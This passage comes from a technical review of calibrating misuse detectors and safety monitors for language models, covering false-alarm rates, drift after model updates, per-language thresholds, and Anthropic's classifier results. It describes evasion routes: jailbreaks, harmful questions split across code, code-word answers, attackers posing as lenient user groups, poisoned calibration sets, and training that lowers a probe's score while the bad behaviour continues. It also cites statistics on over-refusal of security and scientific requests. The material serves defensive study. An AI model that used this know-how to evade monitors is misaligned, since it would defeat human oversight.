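The detector measures the distance between two sets as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between 1,000 pairs of harmless batches. The detector flags a window whose average distance from 20 harmless batches is above that threshold.

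On 14 pairings of attack and harmless data, the detector had a false positive rate of 0.3%. Its recall was 59% when attack queries made up 5% of a window, 94% when they made up 10%, and 100% when they made up 25% or more.

The threshold was the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, so the false positive rate (FPR) should have been about 5%. It was lower because each calibration score came from comparing a single pair of batches, while each new window's score was an average over 20 comparisons, and these averages varied less. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per new window, the FPR was 5.3%. A developer who wants a particular FPR should calculate calibration scores the same way as live scores.

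Larger windows help because random differences between windows shrink while the attack's effect on the average does not. In a test on five of the pairings, recall on windows with 5% attack queries rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500. But each window counts as only one calibration item, so with 1,500 queries per window, the 2,995 items needed to guarantee an FPR of 0.1% at 95% confidence amount to about 4.5 million queries.

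When a detector scores single conversations, hidden misuse in the calibration data mainly lowers recall. With Liu and colleagues' detector, it can also cause false alarms, because the detector compares new traffic with the contaminated data itself. When 5% of the queries in the reference pool were attacks, two batches from the pool still resembled each other, but clean windows differed from both, and the FPR rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. When 1% were attacks, the FPR did not change, but recall on windows with 5% attack queries fell from 60% to 31%.

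#### The same method on real weeks

Liu and colleagues drew their calibration and test windows from the same shuffled pools of queries. But real traffic changes from week to week, and users' queries are related, for instance when many students ask about the same homework. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the same kind of detector on weekly WildChat traffic. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 11.6%.

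In Khilar's tests, thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks. Shuffling individual accounts to create more calibration data also failed, because it removed the relationships between users. Calibrating on whole past weeks worked better. One of Khilar's own detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on the 24 weeks used for development and 1.8% on 17 later weeks. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice their target false-alarm rate.

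Even that is uncertain, because queries from the same week are not independent. Khilar points out that if 960 windows without a false alarm all come from 24 weeks, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 12%, rather than the 0.3% that 960 independent windows would give.

### Differences by customer, profession and language

A detector can have an acceptable average false positive rate (FPR) and still flag one kind of harmless customer in most weeks. Khilar simulated harmless customers who used three or ten accounts to run a standard set of math problems through a model, as a company might when comparing products. Khilar's detector raised an alarm on them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for real extraction. Both these customers and extractors send many queries on one narrow topic, which is what the detector measures.

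Security professionals have a similar problem. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts, and the Iris Cyber Probe showed a similar gap on outside data. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real requests from a college competition in defending computer networks. Language models refused requests with security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. The study measured refusals by the models rather than alarms from a separate detector, but Karne found that detectors respond to wording in much the same way.

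Some of this cannot be fixed with a better detector. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which is about software that tries to identify AI-written essays, gives a lower limit that applies to any detector:

FPR for a group ≥ recall − distance between the group's text and the target text

The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance between penetration testers' prompts and attackers' prompts is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of the attackers' prompts must also flag at least 60% of the testers' prompts. Reducing the testers' FPR to 1% would limit recall on the attackers' prompts to at most 31%. A detector can exceed these limits only by using information that is not in the prompts, such as who the user is, or by looking at more of each user's activity.

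Most of the evidence on languages comes from systems other than misuse detectors. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, built a classifier that sorts news in 16 African languages by topic and passes uncertain articles to a person. They set one confidence threshold on data from all the languages together, so that the correct topic would be among the classifier's candidates 90% of the time. The threshold met this target on average, but the rate was 77.5% for Somali and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin.

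*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An instruction-tuned Olmo model refused more of these prompts in Czech (47.9%) than in Amharic (6.5%), while a Llama model refused more in Amharic (25.0%) than in Czech (11.3%). A developer therefore cannot assume that a language with a high false positive rate on one model will have a high rate on another.

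If a detector scores everything in a language low because it handles the language poorly, it will have a low FPR but also poor recall. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that, by its baseline measure, they refused few safe prompts. But in most of the languages they also refused few unsafe ones, and they refused more when the same prompts were in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covered a wider set of languages and found that safeguards were usually only slightly weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

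### Separate thresholds for each group

Setting each group's threshold on its own harmless traffic gives every group the same FPR. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) compares this approach with its model of a deployed detector, a single threshold set on pooled text.

Suppose 90% of harmless conversations come from ordinary users and 10% from security professionals. The harmless conversations' scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for ordinary users, a mean of 1.5 for security professionals, and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. Misuse scores have a mean of 4 in both groups. The developer wants an overall false positive rate of 0.1%.

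| | Ordinary users | Security professionals |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, one threshold | 0.006% | 0.95% |
| FPR, separate thresholds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recall, one threshold | 56% | 56% |
| Recall, separate thresholds | 82% | 28% |

With one threshold, the professionals make up a tenth of the harmless traffic but get about 95% of the false alarms. Using a separate threshold for each group removes that imbalance and can also catch more misuse. If 90% of misuse comes from ordinary accounts, overall recall rises from 56% to 76% with the same total number of false alarms.

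#### Equal rates or equal costs

Equal FPRs are not always best under the expected-cost rule. Assume again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If misuse makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations in both groups, the rule gives FPRs of 0.08% for ordinary users and 0.10% for professionals, so separate thresholds that each give an FPR of 0.1% are close to ideal. If misuse is ten times as common among professionals, the rule gives them an FPR of 1.5%. Innocent professionals would then face many more false alarms because other people in their group misuse the model.

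The developer has to decide whether a higher FPR for some groups is acceptable, and the answer may depend on the group. A higher FPR is easier to defend for customers who ask about malware than for people who write in Somali. Equal FPRs can also mean unequal protection, since recall in the example falls to 28% for one group. Separate thresholds can also increase human review for some groups. When Vangala and Navya gave each language its own threshold, coverage came close to 90% in all of them, but the share of Somali articles that needed human review rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

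#### Thin data

Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labeled examples per language are enough. They aimed for an error rate of 10%, and with 100 examples the actual rate still varied by about three percentage points between calibration sets. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) got worse results with about 83 examples per language and a 5% limit on the error rate. With a threshold set on English, the error rate exceeded the limit in 12 of 51 languages. With a separate threshold for each language, it exceeded the limit 47% of the time on average across many random splits, which is about what to expect without a safety margin.

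A misuse detector needs much more data per group, but the data are easier to get because the developer can skip labeling if it presumes the traffic harmless. With 2,995 independent conversations in a language, the developer can be 95% confident that the threshold for that language has an FPR of at most 0.1%. But if it set thresholds this way for 51 languages, two or three would probably exceed that rate. For 95% confidence that none does, it needs about 6,900 conversations per language. That is feasible for widely used languages but not for every combination of language, profession and product.

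For smaller groups, a developer can blend the group's own threshold with the pooled one. *SKILL.nb* (2026), which sets thresholds for AI agents' workflows, gives the group's threshold a weight of n ÷ (n + n₀), where n is the number of examples from the group and n₀ is a constant. If n₀ is 3,000, the group's own threshold gets a weight of 9% for a group with 300 conversations and 91% for a group with 30,000. The pooled threshold gets the rest. The blended threshold is less erratic than one set from 300 conversations alone, but it does not guarantee an FPR for any group.

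A developer with 20 confirmed cases will have none in most languages, so it cannot tell whether the thresholds for those languages catch any misuse. Unnoticed misuse also limits recall more in a small group of users if it makes up a larger share of that group's traffic.

#### Attackers who choose their group

Misusers have a reason to join the group with the most lenient threshold. If all misusers in the example passed as security professionals, recall would fall to 28%, half of what a single threshold achieves. Separate thresholds catch more misuse than a single one only if less than about 48% of misuse comes from the professional group.

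How much this matters depends on how easily people can change groups. Anyone with a translation tool can switch languages, and anyone can claim a profession in a prompt. Joining the provider's list of verified organizations is harder. A group's size also limits how many attackers it can hide. Khilar considers attackers who pose as a type of user that makes up 0.25% of accounts, or about 250 users on a service with 100,000 accounts. Khilar calculates that only about 14 impostors could hide among them for twelve weeks before their number could make them detectable.

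Lenient thresholds are therefore safer for groups with verified members than for groups based on language. For languages, improving the detector's scores is better when possible, because attackers gain nothing by switching languages if the detector scores them all alike. The multilingual safety training in *How I Aligned Your Model* cut the Llama model's refusals of harmless prompts to zero in both Czech and Amharic, without a separate setting for either language.

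## Experiments and methods: thresholds after a model update

When a provider replaces the model behind its service, the old threshold can be wrong for four reasons. The new model computes different activations for the same prompt, it writes different responses, it attracts new users with new harmless tasks, and its new abilities may attract more misuse or new kinds of misuse.

When a model update changes the model's activations, only detectors that read those activations are affected. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe two such detectors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*: linear probes and a fine-tuned version of the guarded model's final layer. A standalone classifier has its own weights, so it gives the same text the same score as before the update. Changes in the model's responses affect any detector that reads them, including detectors that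 read whole conversations, which contain the model's earlier responses. New users and new kinds of misuse affect every detector.

### When the flag rate rises after a release

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and flags 0.05% of them. After a release, the flag rate rises to 0.08%, so reviewers get 8,000 alarms a day instead of 5,000. Suppose also that there were 100 cases of misuse a day before the release and the detector caught 76 of them. This threshold would have that recall with the normally distributed scores used earlier (means of 0 and 4).

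The 3,000 extra alarms could all be false if harmless prompts now score higher or if new harmless users write prompts that look suspicious. They could also all be real, which would mean misuse has risen from 100 to about 4,000 cases a day.

Flag-rate matching resets the threshold so that the flag rate returns to its old value, here 0.05%. If the scores have drifted, this is roughly the right correction. If misuse has increased fortyfold, matching lowers recall from 76% to 69%, and the detector misses about 300 more cases a day. It also hides the increase, because the flag rate looks normal again.

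Two measurements can separate the explanations.

| Cause of the rise | FPR on a fixed set of harmless prompts | Share of alarms that are misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in scores | rises to about 0.08% | about 1% |
| New harmless users | stays near 0.05% | about 1% |
| More misuse | stays near 0.05% | about 38% |

If misuse had increased, a reviewer who read 50 alarms would expect to find about 19 cases of misuse, and otherwise probably none or one. Reviewers will be less sure if most of the new alarms are dual-use requests. Several causes can also operate at once.

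### Re-scoring a fixed set of harmless prompts

To measure drift, the developer runs the same stored harmless prompts through both versions of the model and counts how many score above the threshold each time. Reusing the prompts prevents new users and new misuse from affecting the result.

The stored set has to be large. With 100,000 prompts, the old version might flag 50 and the new version the same 50 plus 30 others, which is clear evidence of drift. With 10,000 prompts, the counts would be about 5 and 8, and three extra flags are too few to estimate the size of the drift. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for estimating an FPR to within a relative margin r at 95% confidence:

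n ≈ 4 ÷ (r² × FPR)

To measure an FPR of 0.05% to within a quarter of its value, a developer needs about 128,000 harmless prompts.

Berlin also proposes converting raw scores to a scale on which 0.5 always means an FPR of 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer refits the conversion on harmless data at each release, so other systems that use the score can keep their thresholds. In a test on credit card transactions, the score meant to give an FPR of 0.01% gave 0.0093% on new data, with a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used only one detector, so it did not include an actual update.

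#### When the detector reads responses

After a model update, a developer using a standalone classifier that judges responses has to generate new responses to the stored prompts and score those. Re-scoring the stored conversations would produce the same scores as before, because neither the text nor the classifier has changed.

For a probe that reads responses, the developer can measure the effect of the change in activations separately from the effect of the change in responses. Suppose the probe raises 50 flags on the old model's responses when it uses the old model's activations, 60 on the same responses when it uses the new model's activations, and 80 on responses newly generated by the new model. Then the change in activations accounts for 10 of the extra flags and the change in responses for 20. Some of those 20 may be due to chance, because a model that samples its words writes something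 different each time. The developer can estimate how much the count varies without an update by generating a second set of responses from the old model and counting the flags again.

In a stored conversation, the user's second message replies to the old model's first response, so it may make no sense after the new model's. The labels can also become wrong. If the old model refused a borderline request and the new one answers it, an alarm on the new conversation may be correct even though the old conversation was labeled benign. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found cases where quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, made a model refuse harmful requests less reliably while the quality of its answers stayed acceptable.

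Measuring recall on new responses is harder still, because a safer model produces fewer positives. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, had each model answer prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of safety prompts. Of the responses from three newer models, 1.0% to 4.8% were unsafe. In a test set of 200 responses, that is 2 to 10 positives.

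### What happens to a frozen threshold

Few experiments report the FPR and recall of a fixed threshold before and after an update. Most report only AUROC. In the most detailed exception, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each threshold for an FPR of 1%, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows six of these tests.

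| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
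| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it is an average over many random splits of the data. The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

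Providers usually replace one chat model with another, and these updates changed the FPR less than updates that started from a base model. Of the eight that started from a chat model, two changed the FPR by a factor of two or more. However, Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in most of the base-model tests, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

#### Why low thresholds are more fragile

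Shire and Kim found that most of the change in the false positive rate (FPR) came from shifts in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Using only those two numbers, they could reproduce the change to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 tests.

A shift that raises harmful and harmless scores equally leaves AUROC unchanged but can increase false alarms many times over. If harmless scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, an FPR of 1% becomes 3.4%, one of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, and one of 0.001% becomes 0.0083%. The same shift therefore multiplies false alarms by a larger factor when the target FPR is lower. In the experiments, the FPR at least doubled in ten tests when the target was 1% and in five when it was 5%. Nobody appears to have measured drift at the much lower FPRs that rare misuse requires.

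Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar pattern after distillation, in which developers train a model on text written by a stronger one. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and moved them to versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. AUROC on an independent set of prompts changed by −0.015 to +0.042, but the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, up from 29–42%. Even the starting rates were high because Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold.

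#### Fine-tuning and quantization

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared kinds of update in 2,520 tests on two models. The probes tested were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Quantization lowered the median AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.006, and at most 3.3% of tests in any group had a fall of 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which are small added sets of weights, caused a fall that large in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54%.

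Resetting the threshold cannot repair these losses, because they are losses in ranking. Across all the updates, recall on harmful requests at an FPR of 1% fell by a median of 10 percentage points. That figure is rough, because with about 150 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 1% means one or two false alarms. Duan did not measure how the FPR changed at a fixed threshold. Probes that read responses may be more fragile. In 12 comparisons, their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

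The purpose of the fine-tuning also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. Averaged over the layers they tested, the FPR was off target by a factor of about 1.6 after general training and about 10 after training on the safety data set PKU-SafeRLHF. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side of the boundary that the probe classifies as harmful. If so, a release that makes the model safer could also cause more false alarms. However, they trained only one model on each data set.

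Other work also found that quantization does little to activations. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights in 8 or 4 bits changed the separation of harmful content in activations by at most 4.4%. Recalibrating is still sensible. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated thresholds directly on quantized models, and error rates stayed below the target.

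*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated drift by applying random noise, rotations or a fixed shift to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads, and the classifier's AUROC fell to chance. The real updates above changed AUROC much less, so artificial perturbations are a poor substitute for running the new model.

### Resetting the threshold or retraining the probe

If an update changes the scores but preserves their ranking, resetting the threshold is enough. Shire and Kim re-scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts under the new model and used those scores to set a new threshold. In nine tests, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the reset lowered recall from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% measured before the update. Most of the apparent gain in recall had come from the old threshold being too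 low for the new scores.

In these tests, training a new probe on the updated model would have raised AUROC by a median of only 0.002. Retraining helped more after the fine-tuning in Duan's tests, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases where Duan tried it.

Realignment takes less work than retraining. The developer runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In one of Duan's experiments, realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, with a case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the FPR wrong. The FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. A developer who realigns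 or retrains a probe still has to reset its threshold.

The same is true of retrained text classifiers. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), fine-tuning raised a safety classifier's recall by 6.3 percentage points, but the fine-tuned classifier blocked too many harmless items on one test set in four of five training runs. A combination of the classifier and a probe met the standards for both recall and overblocking after it was readjusted on 300 newly labeled items.

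#### Flag-rate matching, tested

Shire and Kim also tested flag-rate matching on unlabeled traffic. When 1% of the traffic was harmful before and after the update, the method worked, with FPRs of 0.98% to 1.09%. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the method cut the FPR to 0.12–0.31% and recall to 21–23% in the seven tests on one data set. When the share rose to 25%, recall in the same tests fell to 4–5%.

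Hidden misuse in the stored set also raises the threshold, as it does in any calibration set. When ten of the 1,000 stored prompts were harmful and had very high scores, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who can add prompts to the set could raise the threshold on purpose.

#### Losses that harmless prompts cannot reveal

Re-scoring harmless prompts does not measure recall, which matters if a developer trains the new model to lower the detector's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall after such training while the undesired behavior continues.

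Shire and Kim produced such a loss deliberately by fine-tuning a model to lower a probe's scores on one category of harm at a time. For one of three categories, three of five attempts reduced recall by at least 10 points without triggering checks on AUROC or the overall FPR. Re-scoring 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category revealed all three losses. Red-team positives can be used for this check because a large drop on identical prompts shows that something has changed, although they cannot establish recall on real misuse.

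### Correcting for new users

Re-scoring fixes the threshold for the old mix of users, and the new model may have a different mix. Importance-weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new harmless traffic. The weight of an item x is

w(x) = share of new harmless traffic that looks like x ÷ share of old harmless traffic that looks like x

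For a new conversation x with score s, the p-value becomes

p = (total weight of calibration items scoring at or above s + w(x)) ÷ (total weight of all calibration items + w(x))

If all the weights are 1, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same distribution of scores. A new model breaks that assumption for a probe, so the developer has to re-score the calibration items under the new model before weighting them.

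Large weights can prevent alarms altogether. Suppose security professionals grow from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic. With 10,000 calibration items, each professional's conversation has a weight of 10, and its p-value cannot be lower than 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.1%. At a target FPR of 0.05%, the detector could not flag a professional's conversation at any score. If a task did not exist before the release, no calibration items resemble the new conversations and the weight is infinite, so the developer needs new harmless examples of that task.

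Missing labels can also distort the weights. A developer usually estimates them by training a classifier to tell new traffic from old, but the new traffic contains unlabeled misuse. If a type of prompt that used to appear in 1,000 harmless conversations a day now also appears in 3,000 misuse conversations, its estimated weight is 4 when it should be 1. The method then counts the misuse as harmless traffic and raises the threshold, just as flag-rate matching would.

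### Correcting for a new amount of misuse

Label-shift methods make the opposite assumption, that misuse and harmless traffic each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. The developer measures a confusion matrix C, which gives the share of each class that the detector flags and passes, and solves

observed shares of flagged and passed items = C × (share of misuse, share of harmless items)

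With two classes, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction that Pinterest uses, with the flag rate as the measured share.

In the example, the FPR was 0.0492% and recall was 76%, so a flag rate of 0.08% gives a base rate of about 0.04%, or 4,000 cases a day. If drift had caused the rise, this estimate would be completely wrong. Re-scoring the harmless set first and using the new FPR in the formula would avoid that error, but the new FPR would have to be measured very precisely. A relative error of 2% in the FPR changes the estimate by about 130 cases a day, which is more than all the misuse before the release.

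Recall is harder to check without confirmed cases from the new release. If the new misuse took an unfamiliar form and the detector caught only 10% of it, the 3,000 extra true alarms would mean 30,000 extra cases. Recall can vary widely between kinds of harmful text. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in another.

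If the base rate really has risen fortyfold, a developer with a fixed FPR target should keep the threshold unchanged, because the FPR depends only on harmless traffic. A developer using the expected-cost rule should lower it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio cut-off falls from 100 to about 2.5. A developer using flag-rate matching would raise the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

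Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about what has changed. It adjusts a working target αₜ after every conversation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the FPR the developer wants, γ sets the size of each step, and errₜ is 1 if the detector has just flagged a harmless conversation and 0 otherwise. Each false alarm makes the threshold stricter, and each conversation without one makes it slightly more lenient. If αₜ falls below zero, the detector flags nothing until it recovers. Adding up the steps shows that over T conversations, the average rate of false alarms cannot exceed α by more than

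(α₁ + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

With α and α₁ at 0.05% and γ at 0.001%, the excess after one day of 10 million conversations is at most about 0.0005 percentage points.

This guarantee requires no confirmed cases of misuse, since a conversation the detector did not flag cannot be a false alarm. But somebody has to review every alarm, about 5,000 a day in the example, and the bound assumes each verdict arrives before the next conversation. If reviewers consistently mistake one kind of misuse for harmless work, each mistake also makes the threshold stricter.

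A developer cannot control recall this way, because errₜ would have to record misses, which nobody sees. Skipping the reviews and counting every alarm as an error does not work either, because the method would then hold the flag rate at 0.05% and raise the threshold when misuse rises.

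## What deployed detectors show

Most live conversations are unlabeled, so the figures developers publish about their detectors are mostly flag rates, red-team results and comparisons with other detectors. None of these figures measures a detector's recall on real misuse. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, which built the detectors it reports on.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

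Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, while another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

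In tests of an early version of the detector, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused many more requests than later ones. A second version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

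The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% therefore apply to different detectors. Even 0.38% comes to 38,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

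They set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat. To cut costs, they then built a two-stage cascade and set each stage's threshold on a different kind of data. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of internal red-teaming examples, and at that threshold it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if run alone.

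This is a sensible use of red-team examples. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, but anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. The developer can therefore set the first threshold very low, so it matters less that red-team examples differ from real misuse.

The final system first scores each exchange with a linear probe. If that score is high enough, a fine-tuned classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

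| System | Flag rate on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The first three systems' thresholds were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems flagged a smaller share of live traffic. WildChat may contain more suspicious prompts than Anthropic's traffic. A threshold set on data with more suspicious prompts than live traffic produces fewer false alarms than intended, but also misses more misuse. In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, thresholds set on tidy, curated prompts flagged too many real ones.

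#### What a flag rate of 0.05% establishes

In the running example, flagging 0.05% of conversations produces 5,000 alarms a day. Even if all of them were false, the false positive rate (FPR) would be only 0.05%. If misuse occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, at most 100 of the 5,000 alarms are real, so precision is at most 2%.

The flag rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two papers, but this does not by itself show that the detector improved. A flag rate is almost no evidence about recall, and any developer can lower it by raising the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new designs.

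Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, so scientists may get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

Shadow deployment gives a good estimate of how many requests a detector would block on its first day, but not of how people would react. Someone whose harmless request is blocked may rephrase it and set off another alarm, while an attacker may learn to avoid alarms.

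#### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts establishes

Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the final system after about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

This does not mean that the detector misses one harmful request in 198,000, because many attempts fail for other reasons, such as the model refusing, and an attacker who finds a strategy that works can keep using it.

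The count is also too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, the chance would be 48%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

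The time needed to find the one successful attack is more informative. It took 30 hours, so a casual user is unlikely to find a similar one by chance, though a determined expert may do better. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a lot of effort.

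#### A first stage that detects the topic

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage only decides whether the content is about biology. This makes the first threshold much easier to set, because conversations about biology are common enough that a developer can label thousands of them and measure the first stage's recall directly.

The measurement is less useful for requests that attackers disguise as another topic, because these are as rare as other misuse. The second stage still needs examples of misuse, and the system's recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the first stage passes on 95% of biological misuse and the second catches 90% of the misuse it receives, the system catches about 86%. A topic filter also sends every biologist's work to the second stage, so the second stage's workload depends on how many biologists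 use the service.

### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and what priority human review should have, along with a one-sentence explanation.

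At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account from a Chinese news site, reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing because the conversation is already in memory. A separate safety model that rereads everything can add nearly a quarter.

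#### Recall against another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with a reference classifier, which itself makes mistakes. Suppose the reference has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% on the service in the running example. It would flag 90 cases of misuse and about 10,000 harmless conversations. A detector could match 78% of these flags by flagging 7,870 of those harmless conversations and none of the misuse, or by flagging all 90 cases of misuse and 7,780 of those harmless conversations.

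The 78% figure is more informative if most of the reference's flags are correct. That is plausible if "potentially harmful" covers common, minor violations as well as rare, serious ones, but the figure would then mostly reflect the common violations. The 94% figure is probably a better guide to serious misuse, though it excludes any serious misuse that the reference missed.

The false positive rate has the same problem. If self-assessment flags a conversation that the reference did not, that conversation counts as a false alarm, even if it is misuse that the reference missed.

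Shared blind spots could make agreement look better than it should. Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments by imitating a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude will therefore miss what that model misses. If the reference classifier has the same blind spots, the 78% figure will not reflect the misuse that both miss.

Other results suggest that the method can detect kinds of misuse that are missing from its training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from that data, recall on the missing category barely fell, and recall on fraud stayed above 80%. In a test of four model sizes, recall at an FPR of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Since 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, the two figures probably come from different test sets.

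Because the model that answers is also the detector, every new model brings a new detector with it and needs a new threshold.

#### Why a 1% FPR suits review but not blocking

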